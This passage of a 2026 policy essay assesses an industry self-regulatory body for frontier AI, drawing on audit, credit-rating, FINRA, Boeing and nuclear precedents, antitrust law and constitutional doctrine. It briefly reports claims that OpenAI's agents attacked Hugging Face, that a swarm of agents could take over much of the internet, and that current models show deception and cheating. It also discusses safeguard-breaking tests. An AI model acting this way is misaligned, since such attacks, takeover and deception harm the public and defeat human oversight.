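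### Staff, knowledge and the interests of rivals

Thomas expects full-time staff who report to the board to become loyal to the SRO rather than to any one developer. Good pay should help, since an engineer who already earns a market salary has less reason to please a future employer. But the lab employees he would borrow to help draft the rules would return to their companies afterwards.

Under his plan the board approves rules but does not draft them, so the drafters would have considerable power. Suppose a committee has to decide how long testers should try to get past a model's safeguards. An engineer on loan from Northgate argues that four days are enough, because longer tests rarely find anything new. She may sincerely believe it, and she may be the only person there who has seen the results of a longer test. The governors, though most are independent, then vote on a four-day rule without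 considering a four-week one, and they have no way of noticing if four days is too short.

An engineer from a rival lab could notice it. Thomas relies for enforcement on the labs' wish to see one another examined. That wish makes rivals useful sources of evidence, especially about whether a particular lab broke a rule. They are less useful for setting standards, because every lab might prefer the four-day test. In an industry with about six large members, labs could also trade favours by keeping quiet about one another's weak results.

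Rivalry can also bias verdicts in the other direction. If Northgate is about to release a model better than its competitors', delaying it by a month is worth a lot of money to them. Industry governors should therefore be able to submit evidence about a competitor but not vote on its case. Thomas would have the full board hear appeals of disputed enforcement decisions, so the statute would need this rule.

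The companies' advantage in knowledge is much harder to remove than their influence over the budget. Permanent staff could write the first draft of every rule, publish the alternatives they rejected, and limit borrowed engineers to commenting. The law could give testers access to training records and internal models. But the companies would still be the first to know when a new training method had made an old test useless, and the regulator would have to learn it from them or find out late. METR's need for good relations with the companies has already affected what it publishes, and a levy on computing would not have changed that.

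### Keeping industry money out of the standards

Nguyen and colleagues think that board composition has never solved this problem. They would assign three jobs to separate organisations with separate funding from the start. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and it could not use AI companies' money for this work. The labs would instead fund shared testing equipment and software through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Outside institutions would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a body like RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with a civil-liberties non-profit such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

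In the dispute over safeguards, the standards organisation might require a model to withstand 200 hours of attack by experts. The engineering body would build the software that runs and records the attacks, and the outside evaluators would use it to test Northgate's model. Northgate would have to persuade the standards organisation, whose staff it would not pay, to relax the requirement. Getting a more favourable verdict would mean influencing the evaluators, who belong to a different organisation and could not change the standard.

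This is a stronger remedy than an independent majority because it does not rely on governors to resist pressure from their funders. It also need not cost much, since writing standards is far cheaper than testing models. A group of 20 well-paid specialists might need $20 million to $30 million a year. But the authors do not say who would provide this "neutral, non-industry money". Congress is the obvious source, though it has given CAISI little funding. A foundation might pay more reliably, but many large foundations own technology shares, so a strict ban on money from AI companies would rule some of them out.

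Industry money could still influence the results through the shared equipment. If the lab-funded software could not run multi-day tests, evaluators would probably test long-running agents less, whatever the standard required. The people who wrote the standard would also still need the labs to tell them how models were changing.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a similar division of work. Independent technical organisations might write the standards, accredited evaluators would test the models, an SRO might investigate failures, and a federal agency would oversee the system. The similarity suggests that separating these roles could appeal to people who do not share the Roosevelt Institute's politics.

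If somebody else writes the standards, however, the SRO is no longer really self-regulatory. It would only test and enforce, which is close to the narrow role that Steele would accept. It would also lose the speed and expertise in drafting rules that supporters of a full SRO want from the industry. That loss seems worth accepting, because the companies could still give advice in public, and most of the speed comes from changing tests quickly rather than from letting companies vote on them.

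### The labs' own standards body

The objection is strongest against a body that the labs began planning themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the labs had based it on FINRA but that its enforcement powers were still unclear.

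The three companies would be choosing the people who set their standards. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, lists possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. One candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advised CAISI. He may be well qualified, but he would not count as independent under any serious rule. The working group had not yet contacted some of the people on the list.

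The new body would also certify the auditors who check the labs, so an auditor that was too strict with Google would depend for its licence on an organisation Google had helped to found. 李 also reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was doubtful, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating new institutions without solving the problem.

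The companies' 29 September accord with Trump did not supply the missing oversight. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that voluntary self-regulation would need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

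The labs could adopt several of the remedies without waiting for Congress. They could give independent governors a majority, bar them from later jobs at the labs, and let an outside organisation write the standards. But they cannot create a compulsory levy, give testers a legal right to see their rivals' models, or appoint a supervisor with the power to overrule them all.

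## What the record of industry-paid oversight shows

Examiners go easier on a company that can choose and pay them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors of several hundred factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

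Since 1996 Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to file a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure pollutants in its air and water. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

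The researchers and the state regulator randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The research team randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

At the plants under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but when the engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal, and the new rules cut this share by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules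 at once and were more honest at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less, though nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the excess was small. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only when a serious penalty was likely. An AI regulator that could only publish its findings, as in OpenAI's plan, might have less effect.

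Because the researchers changed several things together, they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that almost any reform would have beaten it. That is a reason not to expect an 80 per cent improvement in AI testing, where nobody has shown that evaluators invent results. But the old system failed even though it had certificates, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, so those safeguards alone would not be enough for AI auditors either.

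Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price. The plant still pays, but it can't shop for a lenient auditor or bargain over the fee. That is an argument for Thomas's levy and against OpenAI's proposal to let each lab hire its own auditor.

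### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies started charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so researchers can compare the two agencies over the four years when only Moody's charged issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers, and then S&P's rose to match. The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, and it lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a good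 rating, which is strong evidence that the fees were the cause.

However, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switch and found that agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors. The proposed reason is that companies share more private information with agencies they hire. If so, some of the higher ratings may have been correct. AI evaluators also depend on private information, but a statute could require labs to provide it.

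Later evidence from India makes the innocent explanation harder to accept as a general rule. In 2010 India's securities regulator made rating agencies disclose which of the companies they rated also bought other services from them, such as consulting. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average, where a notch is a step such as A to A+. The gap grew with the amount the company paid. Companies that bought these services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so the higher ratings did not reflect better information. AI evaluators should therefore not be allowed to sell advice to the labs they evaluate.

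Credit ratings can be biased even when investors, rather than issuers, pay for them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study in which a client's existing investments biased participants' ratings. Having Wall Street pay for an AI regulator would therefore not remove the conflict of interest.

The conflict grew more serious before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies were rating securities built from thousands of home loans. The top three agencies' yearly revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating such complex products, according to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Research described in the Review of Finance compared several types of security and found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever type earned them the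 most.

Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007, and by 2010 they had downgraded many from the top grade to junk. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate subcommittee's report, blames competition for market share and pressure from investment banks, but also inaccurate models and too few staff. The last two problems could have led even an honest agency to make some of the same mistakes. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) accepts that issuers inflate ratings by shopping for them, but argues that ending this shopping would not be enough to make ratings accurate.

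The Senate report also describes two problems that could easily recur with an AI regulator. The law required many banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, so issuers often needed a good rating to sell their securities. A compulsory AI test would put testers under the same pressure to give good results, because a pass could be worth billions of dollars. The law also barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' rating models. Congress should let an AI supervisor examine the tests themselves as well as the procedures around them.

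The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, criticised both the reliance on self-regulation and the government's own regulators. It wrote that the regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". They often rated institutions as sound until just before they collapsed. The government had also let financial firms pick their regulators, which led firms to seek out the weakest ones. A single compulsory body for AI would at least prevent developers from doing the same.

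### FINRA's own record

The evidence on FINRA is less direct, because there has been no experiment on it like the one in Gujarat. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 per cent did. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders.

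Roughly half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* reports that 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found work at other firms within a year. These firms tended to have worse records themselves. Egan and colleagues found the most misconduct at firms serving ordinary households and in counties with many elderly people and low levels of education. They suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't know how to check an adviser's past.

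FINRA could have barred more of these advisers, so the study suggests that it was too tolerant. But the study does not show that industry funding was the reason, because it did not compare FINRA with a taxpayer-funded regulator of the same brokers, and the SEC and the states could also have punished the advisers. The data came from BrokerCheck, a free public database where FINRA publishes its members' disciplinary histories, which a regulator determined to protect them would be unlikely to do.

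A better argument for FINRA is that it has the money to examine firms often. In 2012 Spencer Bachus, a Republican congressman who wanted an SRO for investment advisers, pointed out that the SEC had examined only about 8 per cent of them in the previous year. The SEC and FINRA together had examined 58 per cent of brokerage firms. A firm that expects an examination only every decade or so has little to fear from examiners, although frequent examinations are not necessarily good ones.

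The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years since 2012. Its first report, *Securities Regulation* (2012), found that the SEC had given some of FINRA's programmes little or no oversight. In 2021 GAO found that the SEC had no good way to measure whether its oversight worked. The SEC then adopted new measures, and in 2024 GAO reported that the SEC had inspected FINRA's programmes 21 times in three years and said it was meeting its goals.

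The SEC's supervision has become more thorough. Its staff now re-examine some of the firms' cases that FINRA has handled, and return to check whether FINRA has fixed serious problems. But one of the goals for this supervision measures how often FINRA agrees to correct what inspectors find, which is weak evidence of whether investors are safer. GAO also had to leave the inspectors' findings out of its public report because the SEC considered them sensitive. The public would probably learn even less about problems at an AI regulator that handles cyberweapons.

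### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. These employees check designs for the agency while the manufacturer pays their salaries. They failed to prevent a fatal design error in the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017.

The aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know the full extent of the change. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled them, according to a settlement the company reached with the Justice Department in 2021. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March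 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived "undue pressure". The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, so moving all the checks inside the government would not have removed Boeing's influence. Congress responded that December by giving the FAA more say over who could act for it and by creating penalties for supervisors who interfered with those employees.

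One disaster cannot show that delegation makes flying more dangerous overall, and American airlines had an extremely good safety record in the decade before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating heavily. The case is better evidence that regulators can miss changes when the people who know about them have a reason not to mention them. Officials judged the training requirements for the aircraft without knowing how it had changed. AI companies change their models constantly, so the law would need to require developers to report changes, and the regulator would need testers who could check that they did.

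The engineers Thomas would borrow from the labs would be in a similar position to Boeing's employees, so they should not work on decisions about their own employer's models.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies have policed one another with more success. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year, and they fund it themselves. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the other companies' chief executives, which can be very embarrassing for the head of a badly run plant.

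Joseph Rees, a political scientist, explained why this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, the companies believed that one more serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. They also had money at stake, because federal law requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership for coverage and considered the grades when setting premiums.

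Sharing safety methods also cost the companies little, because at the time most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers.

Even so, INPO sometimes needed the government's help. It spent years warning Philadelphia Electric about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees's account suggests that peer pressure became much more effective once the government had shown it would close a plant.

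Emergency shutdowns became much less common over the following decades, and the country has had no other meltdown at a commercial plant. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government tightened its rules in the same years, and nobody can separate the two effects. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor federal inspectors had noticed the damage in time.

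### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's remedies would be easiest to copy for the parts of an AI review that produce measurements. If a regulator reviewed 20 frontier models a year, a strict examiner would perhaps reject two and a lenient one only one, which is too small a difference to show which kind of examiner the regulator had. The Gujarat study had more than 13,000 readings to analyse. But each AI review might include 500 separate tests, and if a second team repeated a random 20 per cent of them, it would have 100 results to compare with the first team's. The second team could also try to break the model's safeguards. If it found an easy jailbreak in two days that the first team had missed in four, the regulator should find out why.

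Repeating the tests would not show whether the regulator was right to allow a release. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a bond eventually defaults or is repaid. But if a regulator approves an AI model and no disaster follows, the model may have been safe, or nobody may yet have tried to misuse it. Approving a model is therefore more like rating mortgage securities in 2006 than rating corporate bonds in 1974. The rating agencies had little experience of how the new securities would behave in a housing crash, and by the time the mistakes were obvious, thousands of ratings were wrong at once. The public can't rely on an AI regulator's concern for its reputation to keep it honest if its errors are likely to stay hidden for years.

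Random assignment would also be harder with perhaps six labs and only a few qualified evaluators. An evaluator needs time to learn how a lab's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in industries where such learning is expensive. The regulator could assign an evaluator to each lab for two or three years and have another repeat part of the work. Most importantly, the lab should not choose either evaluator.

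The labs have only some of the nuclear companies' reasons to police each other. A catastrophe caused by one lab's model could bring severe restrictions on all of them. In June, the government suspended Anthropic's models and, within two weeks, restricted OpenAI's release too. But the labs compete directly, so a smaller scandal at one could win customers for the others. Thomas relies on that rivalry for enforcement, though it would also give the labs a reason to hide their own problems and keep useful safety methods to themselves.

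Congress could strengthen the shared interest by making every frontier lab help compensate the victims if any one lab's model caused a disaster. Each lab would then have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safeguards. The requirement would not apply to foreign developers of open-weight models, and no fund could cover the worst outcomes that Hassabis and Amodei fear.

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could copy INPO's inspections and private grades fairly easily, but as planned, it would also lack the backing of a government agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Philadelphia Electric disregarded years of bad reports from its peers until the commission shut its reactors down.

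## Effects on competition, and the idea of a coordinated slowdown

Unlike the nuclear companies, AI labs compete for customers, so a body that brought them together could harm competition in two ways. Its rules might keep new firms out of the market, or its members might use it to collude. These problems need different remedies. Cheaper testing would help a start-up, but it would not stop Google and OpenAI from agreeing to delay their next models.

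Each problem can also make the other worse, because newcomers often break up a cartel by undercutting it, which they cannot do if rules keep them out. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if companies ask for "barriers to entry" and an antitrust exemption together, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He was giving a personal opinion about Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development, not about the FINRA plan, but Thomas's SRO would also combine new rules with an antitrust exemption.

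### Rules that keep newcomers out

Some costs of a safety rule are the same for a start-up as for Google, and Google can spread them over far more customers. Thomas replies that the costs of taking part "pale beside frontier-scale compute", but gives no figures.

A rough estimate supports him, at least for the largest models. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model on 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Twenty testers each earning $1 million a year would cost about $1.7 million for a month. If their computing cost the same amount, the review would cost about $3.3 million in total.

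| Operations used in training | Cost of renting the chips | Review as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | 24 per cent |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | 2.4 per cent |
| 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | 0.24 per cent |

Labs also pay for researchers, experiments and failed runs, so the review would be an even smaller share of their total spending. But under a threshold based on capability, a start-up that adapted an open-weight model might spend less on training than the review cost. Thomas's levy would mostly solve this problem, because the start-up would pay for testing in proportion to the computing power it bought. The start-up would still need its own safety officers and lawyers.

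Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. That would spare most start-ups, but not the few that threatened the leading labs by catching up with them. Even exempt companies may face some compliance burdens, because a customer such as a bank might refuse to buy from any supplier without a certificate. According to an article in Lawfare, start-ups dispute whether exemptions based on revenue free them from such burdens.

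Training costs are a much higher barrier to entry than testing costs. Some economists fear that training costs make AI a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve most cheaply. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects that view. But if only a handful of firms can afford to enter, losing even one of them to a badly written rule would greatly weaken competition.

Thomas would not let incumbents control the membership threshold, but they would still help write the tests, and a company can use a safety standard against a rival. In the early 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a new safety device for boilers. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the engineering society committee that interpreted the boiler code, and he helped obtain a letter from the committee that cast doubt on Hydrolevel's design. His company's salesmen showed the letter to customers.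 In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. The case is another reason to stop companies from voting on their rivals' models. An AI body could also reserve a board seat for its smaller members, as FINRA does.

Delay would probably hurt a start-up more than fees would. A company that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell would need another $20 million to survive a 30-day wait, which is six times the review's estimated cost. Google could keep selling last year's model while it waited. If testers were scarce, start-ups would also need a guarantee that they would not wait behind the big labs.

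### What investors and critics said

Most of the public argument about competition concerned the June restrictions and Amodei's September essay rather than the FINRA plan. In late June, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that competitive pressure had driven AI's rapid progress, as labs constantly leapfrogged one another. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the restrictions "hugely bearish" because investors might value labs less if the government could delay their best products. Their objections apply less to a review with a fixed deadline, which investors could plan for.

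In September, some critics thought the proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI were partly meant to entrench the two labs against smaller rivals, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Eric Miller argued in *Anthropic Armageddon* that the next breakthroughs were more likely to come from small, "unencumbered developers" than from the established labs. If he is right, an exemption for models below the frontier would fail just when a small developer made its breakthrough.

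Reviews could be especially hard on open-source developers. A developer that gives its model away may have no sales to cover the cost of a review, and it cannot limit a risky release to a few trusted customers. Hassabis proposes giving these developers seats on the board, where they could argue for cheaper tests, but this would not provide money for testing.

David Sacks's warning about China is a stronger argument against a slowdown than against a review. If a review delayed every American model by 30 days, Chinese companies would gain only one month in total, because American labs would keep working on their next models during the review. How much that month would matter depends on the size of the American lead, which testers disagree about. A slowdown in development would keep reducing that lead for as long as the slowdown lasted.

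### When an agreement to wait is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, usually including those to limit output, as illegal "per se" and will not hear any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause might also be illegal per se, since the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

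Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with the labs. But a lab's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on the question, and a lab that lost a private suit could have to pay three times the damages.

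The legal risk depends on how binding the pause is. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and other labs stop work on similar models. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, and high if the labs sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, though one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's product. Notification, inspection and penalties would make the pause work better, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

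Subscribers to the labs' chatbots soon sued over much less than that. Amodei proposed a slowdown on 12 September, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers filed a proposed class action on 18 September, claiming that the four companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, and the subscribers accept that each lab may slow down alone or ask the government for rules. Still, the suit supports Felstead's point that legal risk could deter labs from cooperating, whoever wins.

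### What protection the body would need

Publishing tests and sharing warnings about jailbreaks would need much less antitrust protection than delaying products. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would exempt only sharing information about threats, according to Mills. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. He is right about commitments that each lab makes separately, such as admitting outside evaluators.

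Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, but many wanted government guidance. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law gives labs more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Existing law probably leaves enough room for ordinary safety standards. Relying on it for a slowdown would be risky, because a Justice Department letter would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

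A broad exemption had little political support. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse". An American waiver would also leave the labs exposed to European competition law (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

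Financial history suggests that government supervision can shield an SRO from antitrust suits even when that supervision fails to protect customers. The New York Stock Exchange long made its members charge fixed minimum commissions. The SEC tolerated these rates for four decades before abolishing them in 1975. Weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the rates because the SEC supervised them. An exemption for AI should therefore list the kinds of cooperation it covers, exclude agreements about prices or customers, and expire unless Congress renews it.

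Thomas wants Congress to pass an antitrust exception, and suggests that until it does, the president could use the Defense Production Act to protect a voluntary body. Felstead thinks a legal duty to stop would be cleaner than an exemption. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, they would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with their competitors to stop.

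### Hassabis's slowdown clause

Hassabis briefly suggests that, if the situation were serious enough, his Standards Body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. Coordinating one would be a much greater power than reviewing releases, because it would affect research that a lab had no immediate plans to sell.

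The case for a coordinated slowdown starts with the difficulty labs have in slowing down alone. Anthropic has said that if it paused by itself, another lab would take the lead. In February it dropped a commitment to delay potentially dangerous research on its own when it lacked a significant lead, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking every lab to pause for six months, but no lab did. If all the labs would accept a delay that none would risk alone, somebody has to coordinate it.

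In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind about slowing down partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He also thinks extra time has become more useful, because current models show real deception and cheating that researchers can learn to prevent. He compares studying the weak models of 2023 to learn how to align later ones to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

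There are also serious arguments against a coordinated slowdown. Slower progress would delay medicines as well as dangers, and Amodei himself writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The labs may also be the wrong groups to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed slowing down. When more than 1,100 lab employees signed a statement in favour of an international slowdown, critics asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the labs could stop themselves, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The collective-action problem is a good answer to those critics, but it does not show that the labs should control the remedy.

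If the board could call a slowdown, the leading lab would have a reason to vote for one just before a rival overtook it, and the rival would have a reason to vote against it. The body's testers should therefore supply the evidence, and a government supervisor should decide without a vote by industry governors. But the president could dismiss that supervisor, and Trump has rejected limits on AI, so the power might go unused in a real emergency. Congress could reduce that risk by writing into law what triggers a slowdown. It would also need to settle "what lifts it, and who adjudicates", as Anthropic puts it.

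Compliance would be hard to define. Amodei says that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. That is sensible but too vague to enforce. A cap on computing would be easier to check, but labs could still advance by improving their methods, and several of Anthropic's best models in 2026 used less computing than outsiders had assumed. A narrower order might work better, such as one forbidding labs to use a model to help build its successor if it had failed a safety test.

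Amodei would place evaluators inside each lab to catch cheating, with access like an employee's. They would watch training as well as finished models, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could check computing bills and records of how a model was used. But they would struggle to notice a lab that ran small experiments, saved up the improvements and put them all into one large model the day the slowdown ended. A lab that did this could gain far more than it would lose to an ordinary fine.

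If foreign labs keep working at full speed and do not depend on American progress, an American slowdown, however long, could delay the world's first model at a given level of danger by no more than the Americans' original lead. Suppose Chinese labs are eight months behind. If American labs work at half speed for a year, they make six months' progress while the Chinese labs make twelve, and the lead falls to two months. If the lead had been four months, the Chinese labs would catch up after eight months.

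Testers' estimates of the American lead over China are well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Chinese labs might also slow down, since some of them learn from American models by distillation, but nobody knows by how much. Amodei proposes coordinating with authoritarian governments too, and admits that their compliance would be hard to verify. If China didn't take part, a long general slowdown would mostly give away the American lead. A pause of a few weeks to fix a fault testers found in a particular model would give up much less of that lead, and the supervisor could order one without an agreement among the labs.

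## Whether the Constitution allows it

Courts would probably uphold an AI regulator modelled on FINRA if a government agency had to confirm its most serious decisions before they took effect. A regulator that could keep a model off the market on its own authority could easily lose in court. The main obstacle is the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that private bodies may not use government power unless a government agency controls the result.

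### Coal, railways and telephone charges

In 1935 Congress let some coal producers set working hours for the others. If companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with unions representing most of the miners, the agreement bound the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck down this provision in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) because it gave private companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs.

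Congress then let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's control. Google and OpenAI would have the kind of power the Court rejected in 1936 if they could write a test that bound Anthropic, but they would be more like the coal boards of 1940 if they could only propose the test to an agency that was free to rewrite it.

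A dispute over Amtrak, the national passenger railway, fell in between. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and a federal agency to write performance standards jointly, and freight railways sued. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the freight railways because the agency could not overrule Amtrak. The Supreme Court threw out that ruling two years later, but only because it considered Amtrak part of the government. Congress had called Amtrak private, but the president appointed seven of its nine directors.

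The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecom companies pay into a fund for underserved customers, and a private company prepares the financial projections used to set each quarter's charge. The Court upheld this arrangement. The FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget, gave it directions and could review its work from scratch. The company was, in the Court's words, "just doing arithmetic" and made no policy.

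Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, concluded that the Court had left the basic legal test unchanged. But an AI regulator would go well beyond arithmetic and make policy choices, such as how many hacking puzzles a model may solve before it counts as dangerous. If the SRO's staff replaced an outdated test with a stricter one, they would in effect be writing a new rule. The supervisor should therefore be able to stop or change any test before a lab has to pass it. A five-day limit on objections would let the SRO keep most of its speed.

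### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

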